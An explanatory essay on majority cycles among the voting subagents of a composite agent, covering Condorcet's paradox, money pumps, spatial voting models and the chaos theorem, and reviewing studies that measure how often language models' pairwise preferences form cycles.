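# Majority cycles among subagents and structure-induced equilibrium

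## What a majority cycle among subagents is

A majority cycle occurs when, in a series of majority votes, one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. This can happen in a committee even when every member has consistent preferences. It can also happen within a single agent made up of parts that vote. Those parts might be a person's conflicting aims, or modules in a program that each rank its possible actions differently. If a majority vote among the parts decides what the agent does, the agent can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though none of its parts has cyclic preferences. An outsider can then lead the agent around the cycle repeatedly, charging it for each step. Political scientists studying the same problem in legislatures found that rules about who may propose what can keep an outcome in place even where the votes alone would cycle forever.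 They call such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium.

A subagent is a part of an agent that has its own consistent preferences over what the whole does. An agent is composite if its choices result from combining its subagents' preferences. Subagents need not be conscious or even physically separate. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe a person in roughly this way, as the product of many social influences that may disagree. One of their examples is somebody who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club. The club gives this person reasons to choose smoky whiskies over others, while the group gives no reason to choose one brand over another. They argue that there is no common scale on which to add the two influences.

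Economists more often describe an agent by a single utility function, which assigns a number to every option so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. This works only if the agent's preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If u(A) is the number assigned to A, an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). No number is greater than itself, so no utility function can represent that agent's preferences.

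### Condorcet's example

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic case in the 1780s. It needs only three voters and three options. Here the voters are the subagents of one composite agent.

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The majority relation ranks each pair of options by which one more subagents prefer. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, subagents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and subagents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, which makes the majority relation a cycle. Each row of the table is transitive, but the cycle arises because a different pair of subagents makes up the majority each time.

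A money pump is a series of trades, each accepted for a small fee, that returns an agent to its starting point poorer. Suppose the composite agent holds A and has 10 units of money, and every subagent will vote to pay a fee of 1 for an option it prefers. A trader offers C for A at that fee. Subagents 2 and 3 vote yes, and the agent now holds C and 9 units. The trader then offers B for C, and subagents 1 and 2 vote yes, which leaves 8 units. Finally, the trader offers A for B, and subagents 1 and 3 vote yes. The agent holds A again but has only 7 units, and the trader can repeat the same three offers.

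Every subagent voted for two of these three swaps. Each swap it supported moved the agent up one place in that subagent's ranking, and the swap it opposed moved the agent down two. Majority voting counts only the direction of each preference, so two subagents with small gains outvote one with a large loss, and all three end the round where they began, but with less money between them.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who pays the dean $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the candidate has the original offer back and has lost $60. Philosophers conclude from cases like this that cyclic preferences are irrational, at least for an individual.

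The candidate might avoid the pump by foreseeing the later trades and refusing the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reply that foresight is not enough. Philosophers had already devised a pump that works on agents who use backward induction, reasoning from the last trade back to the first. Critics could object that this reasoning makes an agent keep trusting its own future rationality at points it could reach only by behaving irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the objection with a sequence in which backward induction recommends, at every choice, a move that ends the sequence. Their agent is a single chooser, though. Subagents who look ahead may vote strategically, and how much the trader gains would then depend on how they vote.

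A designer could instead add a stopping rule that eliminates any option that loses a vote. This ends the loop, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that the order of the votes then decides the result. With Condorcet's rankings, a first vote between A and C eliminates A, and B then beats C. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins, and if it is between B and C, A wins. The last option to enter always wins, so the agenda setter, who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order, can get any of the three.

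Bar-Hillel and Margalit also describe cyclic choices that no trader can exploit. Suppose that runner A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C beats A with probability 0.65. A gambler who always backs the likelier winner of a two-runner race will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and will be right each time. In a race between A and B, a trader cannot offer to swap the gambler's bet on A for a bet on C, because C is not running. The gambler might pay to change the race, but would stop paying at the race with the best odds. The gambler avoids exploitation because the value of a bet depends on the rival runner. The subagents in Condorcet's table rank the options themselves, whatever else is on offer, so the composite agent does not have this protection.

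### The same cycle inside one person

Social scientists have long judged cyclic preferences differently in groups and individuals. Most people see a mistake when a person's preferences cycle, but hardly anyone calls a committee irrational for cycling, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn argued in 1970 that it is unreasonable to demand transitivity of group choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit find that some decisions fit neither category. A panel of doctors choosing a treatment for one patient uses a group's procedure for an individual's purpose. Somebody who knows nothing about computers and buys whichever model most of the magazines recommend is an individual using a group's procedure. A composite agent belongs with these mixed cases.

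In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) examined the usual assumption that it is. Philosophers and economists commonly suppose that a person's choices accurately reflect their values. It is also well known that if the choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, an observer can treat the person as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This provides a way to measure individual utility that seems to have no counterpart in collective choice. But transitivity is one of these axioms, and Condorcet's table shows how it can fail if the person decides by something like a vote among several criteria. Whether individual choice has the supposed advantage therefore depends on how the person reaches decisions internally.

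The mathematician Kenneth May had already tested this experimentally. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe, even approximately, what people prefer in many economic situations, because they judge options by several criteria at once. He had 62 college students choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain looking and well off. Candidate B was intelligent, very good looking and poor. Candidate C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. The candidates therefore rank A, B, C on intelligence; B, C, A on looks; and C, A, B on wealth. These are the same three rankings as in Condorcet's table, with qualities in place of voters.

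Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, reports that the students saw the candidates only in pairs, at different times. They had to choose one candidate from each pair, with no ties allowed. Seventeen of the 62 students gave the same circular answers, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A student who always chose the candidate who was better on two of the three qualities would answer this way. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent, as if intelligence had outweighed the other two qualities.

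The fact that 17 of the 62 students gave circular answers proves little by itself. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so 62 students tossing coins would produce 15 or 16 circular answers on average. The direction of the cycles is much better evidence. All 17 went in the direction a majority vote predicts, which would have a 1 in 131,072 chance of happening if both directions were equally likely. May concluded that researchers should stop asking whether preferences are transitive and ask instead, "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?"

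Some critics were less convinced and blamed the missing option of a tie. The sociologist Arnold Rose, whose 1957 experiment Moscati also describes, asked 74 students to say which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. Rose counted 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the first set did not recur. Those that recurred involved crimes the students had judged nearly equal. Rose attributed the circular patterns to carelessness and to forced choices between equals. That may well be right about the crimes, but it fits May's students less well, since careless answers should have produced some cycles in the opposite direction. Still, May ran an informal test with imaginary partners and did not repeat it.

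Later evidence is mixed. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, an experiment with repeated choices between potential romantic partners, four models that assume transitivity all fitted the choices better than four models that allow cycles. May had constructed his candidates so that a vote among their qualities would cycle, and most sets of candidates will not have that pattern. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) looked for real cycles in two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. People decide faster and more consistently when they strongly prefer one option, so response times and repeated choices together can reveal a preference that choices alone would leave in doubt. Among the sets of options for which this method revealed the preferences, 19 percent in one dataset and 14 percent in the other involved a cycle that random error could not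 explain.

Some people do have cyclic preferences, at least some of the time, but it is less clear whether a vote among criteria causes them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues most often found chains of small trade-offs, in which people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then took a large cut in that chance for a large gain in money. Leibo and colleagues offer another mechanism. In their example, a person's health-conscious side prefers a beach holiday to the mountains, the adventurous side prefers the mountains to a cultural trip, and the intellectual side prefers the cultural trip to the beach. They call this an intra-personal Condorcet cycle, but no vote takes place. The way each question comes up makes one side prominent, and that side settles the comparison alone.

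The doubts about human psychology do not apply to an agent deliberately built to vote, because its cycle follows from the voting rule and the rankings. Requiring a larger majority does not rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a chooser who compares options on twelve equally important dimensions and accepts one over another only if it is better on at least eleven. With twelve options, this rule can still produce a cycle. This happens if the first dimension ranks the options from 1 to 12, the second ranks them from 2 to 12 and puts option 1 last, and so on. Each option then beats the next on eleven dimensions, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven. Only unanimity is certain to rule out such cycles, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

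Other ways of combining rankings can't solve the problem in general either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule can simultaneously accept every possible set of individual rankings, respect every unanimous preference, rank each pair of options by the voters' views of that pair alone, avoid making one voter a dictator, and always produce a transitive result. Majority voting meets all of these conditions except transitivity.

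Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthened the result by showing that any rule that meets the other conditions will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through every option, so no option comes out on top. Leibo and colleagues are not worried by Arrow's theorem when the voters are influences on one person. They point out that people are inconsistent anyway, and that someone in whom one influence always won would be a fanatic. A designer has more reason to worry, because traders and agenda setters can exploit the inconsistency.

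### Outcomes as points in a space

Three separate options are enough to show a cycle, but many decisions concern amounts. Political scientists draw the possible outcomes of such decisions as points in a space with one axis for each issue the agent must settle. Suppose a composite agent must decide how much money and time to give a project, each in suitable units, so that an outcome is a pair of numbers. Each subagent has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to that point. The three subagents are named after their ideal points, A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4).

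The status quo is the outcome in force until a proposal defeats it. Let it be (2,2). The table gives the squared distance from each ideal point to three outcomes. Squaring the distances avoids square roots and doesn't change their order.

| Outcome | From A (0,0) | From B (4,1) | From C (1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| (2,1) | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Somebody proposes (2,1). It is nearer to A and B than the status quo, (2,2), is, so it wins two votes to one and becomes the new status quo. Somebody then proposes (1,1), which wins because A and C prefer it to (2,1). Finally, somebody proposes returning to (2,2), and B and C vote for it. The agent is back where it started, and with a fee of 1 per change it has lost 3.

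This cycle is easy to miss if the subagents vote only among their three ideal points. In those votes, outcome A beats both B and C, while B and C tie because subagent A is equally far from each. But subagents B and C both prefer a compromise such as (2,2) to outcome A.

The win set of an outcome is the set of all outcomes that a majority prefers to it. For instance, the win set of (2,2) contains (2,1). The core is the set of outcomes whose win sets are empty, meaning that no proposal can defeat them. If the agent had a core, it could settle there, and no trader could move it by a majority vote.

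The core, the set of outcomes that no majority can defeat, is empty. If an outcome is not on the line through the ideal points of subagents A and B, a small move directly towards that line brings it nearer to both points, so A and B will vote for the move. The same is true for the other two pairs. An outcome in the core would therefore have to lie on all three lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common. By the chaos theorem from political science, a chain of majority votes can then lead from any outcome to any other.

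This assumes that any subagent may propose any alternative. In the cycle above, the first two proposals each changed one of the two quantities, but the third, from (1,1) back to (2,2), changed both. The agent's designer can decide whether the rules of procedure allow such a proposal. Can rules of this kind give an agent stable choices when its majority relation has none?

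## Testing whether the subagents' votes will cycle

Restricting proposals has drawbacks, and some composite agents don't need the restriction because their subagents' votes never cycle. A designer who knows the subagents' preferences can often check this before building the agent. An auditor who sees only the agent's choices has to infer it from them, which is harder.

### One issue

If every option lies on a single line, such as an amount of money, majority voting has a stable winner when each subagent's preferences are single-peaked, a condition the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948. Single-peaked means that a subagent has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The winner is the median of the subagents' favourite points.

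Suppose the subagents with ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4) vote only on the first issue, money. Their ideal amounts are 0, 4 and 1, so the median is 1. A and C will vote against any larger amount, and B and C will vote against any smaller one, so no other amount can defeat 1. The same reasoning works for any odd number of subagents.

Options that are not amounts can also pass this test if they can be arranged along a line so that every ranking is single-peaked. With three options, such an arrangement exists exactly when at least one option is nobody's last choice, and that option goes in the middle. In Condorcet's table each option comes last once, so no arrangement works. Votes can still avoid a cycle when the options fail the test. For example, if three out of five subagents share a ranking, every vote follows that ranking, however the other two rank the options.

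### Two or more issues

A second issue usually destroys this stability. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out what a core requires when there is more than one issue. His condition applies to an odd number of subagents with different ideal points, each preferring outcomes closer to its own. An outcome is in the core only if it is one subagent's ideal point and the others can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. A proposal to move away from such an outcome gets at most one vote from each pair, because a move that brings one member nearer to its ideal point takes the other further from its own. The subagent in the middle votes against every move, so no proposal gets a majority.

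With three subagents, Plott's condition means that the three ideal points must lie on one straight line. From A, B lies in the direction (4,1) and C in the direction (1,4), which are not opposite. The directions from B and from C to the other two points are not opposite either, so this agent has no core.

Even when the condition holds, a small change in one ideal point can break it. Suppose five subagents have ideal points at (2,2), (0,0), (4,4), (0,4) and (3,1). The second and third points lie in opposite directions from (2,2), as do the fourth and fifth, so (2,2) is in the core. If the last ideal point moves from (3,1) to (3,1.1), three of the five subagents will vote for a small step from (2,2) up and to the right, and the core is empty. Ideal points that come from training or estimation will almost never line up exactly, so simple majority voting is likely to have no core when an odd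 number of subagents vote on several issues.

### Larger majorities

Another option is to require more than a simple majority to change the status quo. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with d issues, the core is never empty if a proposal needs more than d/(d+1) of all the votes to pass. If it needs that share or less, the core is empty for some sets of preferences. The proof assumes that the possible outcomes form a bounded region without holes or dents, and that preferences are continuous and convex. Preferences are convex, roughly, if a subagent that likes two outcomes at least as much as a third also likes any compromise between them at least as much as the third.

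For two issues the bound is two thirds, so A, B and C would have to be unanimous. No move from a point inside the triangle formed by their ideal points pleases all three, so the agent would be stuck at any status quo inside it. Requiring unanimity ends the cycle, but the starting point then largely determines the outcome.

Adding a fourth subagent can be a less drastic solution. A majority of four is three votes, or 75 percent, which already exceeds two thirds. If the new subagent's ideal point is (4,4), the core is (2.5,2.5), where the line from A to the new point crosses the line from B to C. If any of the four ideal points changes slightly, the lines still cross, but at a different point.

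Greenberg's bound also fits Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example, in which a majority of eleven out of twelve still cycles. When there are k options that can be ranked in any order, a rule must require more than (k−1)/k of the votes to always avoid cycles. With twelve options, that means more than eleven twelfths, so eleven votes out of twelve are not enough.

In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found that, under stronger assumptions, a 64 percent threshold is enough for any number of issues. The voters must be so numerous that their ideal points form a smooth distribution, and each must prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal point. The density of ideal points must also be concave, which rules out two separate camps with a gap between them. Under these assumptions, no proposal can win 64 percent of the votes against the average of all the ideal points. The table compares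 Greenberg's bound with 1 − (d/(d+1))^d, the worst case when the ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region.

| Number of issues | Share to exceed for any ideal points | Share to exceed for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |

The right-hand column never rises above 63.2 percent, but this is little help with an agent that has only a few subagents. Two votes out of three are 66.7 percent, so every vote in the cycle among (2,2), (2,1) and (1,1) would pass a 64 percent rule.

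### How often random rankings cycle

If the subagents' rankings are not yet known, a common benchmark assumes that each subagent picks its ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three options have six possible rankings, so three subagents can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The votes cycle if the subagents hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or ACB, CBA and BAC, one each. Each set can be assigned to the three subagents in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle.

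With very many voters, the chance of a cycle among three options rises to 8.8 percent. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a general formula for the chance that some option beats every other. For three options, that chance is 3 × (1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)), or 91.2 percent. The 1/3 is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. It is positive because a voter who ranks A above B is more likely to rank A above C.

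More options make a stable winner less likely. With seven options, the probability that one beats all the others is at least 63 percent, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) derives how fast this probability shrinks for a fixed, odd number of voters once there are many options. Quadrupling the number of options halves the probability with three voters, and multiplying it by eight cuts the probability to a quarter with five. These figures understate the chance of a cycle, because the other options can form one even when a single option beats them all.

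Real preferences are rarely this random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls the assumption highly unrealistic. It reports a simulation with 15 voters whose preferences came from positions in a space. One option beat all the others in 98 percent of cases when there were three options, and in 59 percent when there were fifty. But *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists examples of real cycles in the American, Swedish and Norwegian legislatures.

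Cycles are more likely when votes are close. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that when every pairwise vote is nearly tied, a stable winner is much less likely than under random rankings alone. A designer can get a better estimate by drawing many sets of options from the agent's actual task and counting how often its subagents' votes cycle.

### Counting cycles when the subagents are hidden

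An auditor can test a language model for cycles without a list of its subagents, by asking it to choose between every pair of options and counting the circular triads, which are sets of three options whose comparisons form a loop. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends an old measure for this, the coefficient of consistency. It equals 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. A score of 1 means that there are no cycles.

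The auditor can calculate the number of circular triads, T, without inspecting every triad. If option i beats s_i others, then T is the total number of triads minus the sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2 over all options. In Condorcet's cycle each of the three options beats one other, so T = 1 − 0 = 1, which is the maximum for three options, and the score is 0. Fifty options form 19,600 triads, of which at most 5,200 can be circular. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce 4,900 circular triads on average, for a score of about 0.06. If comparing every pair is impractical, the auditor can compare a random selection of pairs and estimate the rate of circular triads from those triads in which all three pairs were compared.

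The score doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answers again. A procedure that picks a new random ranking for each run gets a perfect score every time, and one that always repeats the same cycle scores badly even though its answers never change. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure agreement between runs separately. They had three models rank homeless households for housing help and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least from run to run.

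### Looking for several orderings in one model

Some circular triads are noise, because a model that is nearly indifferent between three options may give answers that form a loop by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain the inconsistencies in seven open-weight language models.

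Each model did four tasks, with 50 items per task. The tasks were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers asked about each of a task's 1,225 pairs several times. They used four versions of the prompt, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters, so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference.

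The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B in 60 percent of its answers and B over C in 70 percent. If the model is comparing noisy scores on a single scale, the gap between A and C must be at least as wide as the gap between B and C, so the model should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. Any shortfall measures how badly the answers violate the property.

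Small samples produce some shortfalls by chance, so the researchers fitted a curve in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their average win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They remained when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time, although the typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

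A shortfall can occur without a cycle. If A beats C 65 percent of the time in the example above, the property fails, but most answers still rank A over B over C. A single ordering can also produce a shortfall. If the model's judgements of A are much noisier than its judgements of B and C, A can have the highest score and still beat C less reliably than B does. A failed test therefore rules out a single ordering with independent noise that is the same for every item, but not one with uneven noise.

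The researchers then fitted a model with up to five orderings. To answer a question, the model draws one ordering at random, with fixed probabilities. It then either tosses a fair coin, which allows for random answers, or compares the two items' scores in that ordering. The larger the difference in scores, the more likely it is to choose the higher-scoring item. The effective number of orderings measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 1 if one ordering has all the probability, 2 if two orderings are equally likely, and about 1.4 if they are split 90 to 10.

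| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly. The highest values are also less certain, because the method allowed at most five orderings. In trials on artificial data, it recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable at five. In most cases the mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

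Some of the orderings seem to reflect different values. When Chawla and colleagues applied the method to human answers to the car dilemmas, 59 percent of the weight went to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 percent to one that protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the first. But several models had multiple orderings for city populations, where values should play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than disagreement between subagents.

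The mixture also doesn't explain all of the evidence. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, yet the method found only one ordering there. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task came out at 1.00, even though their answers failed the test for a single ordering with ordinary noise. Something other than a mixture must explain those failures, unless the method missed some orderings.

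### A mixture is not a vote

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a "parliament of thoughts". They mean that the models behave as if their answers came from several orderings, and they do not claim that any mechanism inside the model corresponds to these orderings. Even if the orderings did exist inside a model, drawing one for each answer would not be the same as voting.

If the subagents hold Condorcet's three rankings with equal weight, a composite agent that votes will choose A over B every time. A mixture will choose A over B in two thirds of its answers and B over A in the rest, so the majority for A exists only in the auditor's tally of those answers.

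This changes how a trader can exploit the agent. The voting agent will pay to go from B to A but never to go back, so the trader needs a cycle of at least three options. A mixture that draws a new ordering for every offer will sometimes pay to swap A for B and later pay to swap B for A, so a trader can exploit it with only two options. If the mixture keeps the same ordering for the whole series of trades, nobody can pump it. An auditor should therefore check whether a model's answers agree within one conversation as well as across separate ones.

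Repeated answers can rule out a mixture of consistent orderings if the rates at which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to clearly more than 2. A consistent ordering can agree with at most two of these three comparisons, so the rates in any mixture of such orderings add up to at most 2. An equal mixture of Condorcet's three rankings reaches this limit, with a rate of two thirds for each comparison, while a majority vote among three subagents with those rankings gives a total of 3. A total that is not clearly above 2 is inconclusive, because a noisy vote could also produce it.

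### Whether stronger models cycle less

Language models also appear to become more consistent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. The probability that three outcomes formed a cycle fell as models grew, and was below 1 percent for the largest, compared with 25 percent for random answers. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

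Answers from both orders need to be combined because the order of the options can determine which one the model picks. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by picking the first option, so they count such answers as a tie.

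These findings conflict with those of Chawla and colleagues less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, and a model can have almost no cycles and still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Their utility model also allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, so it can fit some of those violations. The choice of options probably matters too. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which cycles were more common among options of similar quality, whereas Mazeika and colleagues used options as different as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

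Later studies mostly support the trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, instead of only stating a preference. The strongest were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that most strongly favoured one position. On professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance.

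Two other studies found few cycles in newer models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), between 95.7 and 100 percent of the tested triads were transitive, with OpenAI's frontier models at 100 percent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each subject predicted an average of 94.4 percent of new choices across seven models and four subjects.

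Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test and got worse results. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved A, and the improved A to A, its preferences form a cycle. The researchers measured the share of comparisons in which a statement's win rate never fell as the statement improved. Without reasoning, the share was 41.3 percent for the standard version of GPT-5.4 and 54.1 percent for the smaller Mini. With reasoning, the shares rose to 58.6 and 74.3 percent.

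The results show that a model can pass the usual tests on a fixed list of options and still become inconsistent when the options change slightly. They do not mean that GPT-5.4's preferences are cyclic half the time, because a single small dip counts as a failure in this test. The larger standard version did no better than Mini, but reasoning helped both. An auditor should therefore test variations of the options the agent will actually face, with the same reasoning settings it will use.

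### Why a few cycles still matter

A cycle rate below 1 percent can still leave many cycles. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form about 20.7 million triads, so a rate of even 0.1 percent would mean more than 20,000 cycles. A trader needs only one of them to exploit the agent.

Rare cycles also matter to anyone who wants to replace the votes with a single score. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle.

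One half of the proof is the same argument that rules out a utility function for cyclic preferences. For the other half, suppose there are no cycles or ties. Then some response beats all the others, and it gets the highest score. Among the remaining responses, another beats the rest, and it gets the next highest score. Repeating this gives every response a score that agrees with every majority vote.

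Liu and colleagues also prove that with at least three people judging, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that each person draws a ranking at random, though some rankings may be more likely than others. People who agree about most responses for good reasons may produce far fewer cycles. Other training methods avoid the problem by letting a model give different responses with set probabilities instead of always giving the highest-scoring one.

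This proof is about human voters, but it also applies to subagents. If the subagents' votes cycle, any reward model trained on those votes must contradict the majority on at least one pair of options in each cycle.

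## Working out how far a cycle can be exploited

The cycle from (2,2) through (2,1) to (1,1) stays close to the three ideal points, so none of its outcomes is very bad for any subagent. The chaos theorem implies that a trader who chooses the proposals can move the agent much further from those points, even to outcomes every subagent dislikes. How much the trader can gain depends on where the ideal points are and how far ahead the subagents look.

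### The chaos theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved the theorem in two stages. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he assumed that each voter prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal point. Under that assumption, if there is no core, a chain of proposals leads from any outcome x to any other outcome y, and each proposal beats the one before it.

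*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this to much more general preferences. Each voter needs only a continuous utility function, and no two voters may have the same preferences throughout any small region. The chains can reach even Pareto-dominated outcomes, where another outcome is better for at least one voter and worse for none. Similar results hold for other rules, such as weighted voting without ties, under which one group can always get its way however the voters split into two groups.

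The political scientist Norman Schofield proved a related theorem for differentiable preferences in 1978, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of the proofs. Schofield studied continuous paths, along which the outcome moves in tiny steps, each supported by a majority. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, warns that people often confuse this theorem with McKelvey's. McKelvey's chains have to jump across the space. With only two issues, a continuous path cannot go much beyond the outcomes that are not Pareto-dominated. For subagents A, B and C, those outcomes form the triangle between their ideal points.

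### A path out of the triangle

The setter can find each jump by reflection. Suppose the agent with ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4) starts at (1,1). Reflecting (1,1) across the line through B and C gives (4,4). A point and its reflection are equally far from every point on the line, so subagents B and C are indifferent between (1,1) and (4,4). If the setter proposes a point slightly nearer to the line, such as (3.9,3.9), both will vote for it.

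The setter can now reflect (3.9,3.9) in the line through A and B, which gives about (5.28,−1.61). A and B will vote for (5.2,−1.5), which is slightly nearer to both of them. Reflecting (5.2,−1.5) in the line through A and C gives about (−5.29,1.12), so A and C will vote for (−5.1,1.1). The table gives the distance from each ideal point to each outcome.

| Outcome | From A | From B | From C | Subagents in favour |
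|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the start | 1.41 | 3.00 | 3.00 | |
| (3.9,3.9) | 5.52 | 2.90 | 2.90 | B and C |
| (5.2,−1.5) | 5.41 | 2.77 | 6.92 | A and B |
| (−5.1,1.1) | 5.22 | 9.10 | 6.75 | A and C |
| (1,1) again | 1.41 | 3.00 | 3.00 | A, B and C |

Each subagent voted for two of the three moves away from (1,1), and the outcome is now much further from every subagent's ideal point than (1,1) was. When somebody proposes (1,1) again, all three vote for it, which completes the cycle.

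With a fee of 1 per change, as in the earlier examples, the agent loses 4 units of money in each round. That fee is unrealistic here because the winning pairs gain very little from the outward moves. Suppose instead that each subagent values one unit of money as much as one unit of distance. A move then wins only if the fee is less than the gain of each subagent in some pair. The trader can therefore charge just under 0.10 for the move to (3.9,3.9), 0.10 for the move to (5.2,−1.5) and 0.17 for the move to (−5.1,1.1). A gains 3.80 and B gains 6.10 from the return to (1,1), so they will accept any fee below 3.80.

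The whole round earns the trader about 4.17, compared with 1.16 for the cycle through (2,2) and (2,1). Over nine tenths of the 4.17 is the fee for undoing the damage. A and C already prefer (1,1) to (5.2,−1.5), so the trader could skip (−5.1,1.1) and still earn 4.12. A path that went much further out would earn more, because the subagents would pay more to come back.

### Why the path can lead anywhere

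For three subagents, a short proof shows that the setter can use reflection to move the outcome as far out as it likes. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle has a radius r equal to twice the triangle's area divided by its perimeter. Here the area is 7.5 and the perimeter is 12.49, so r is about 1.20. The circle's centre is at about (1.65, 1.65).

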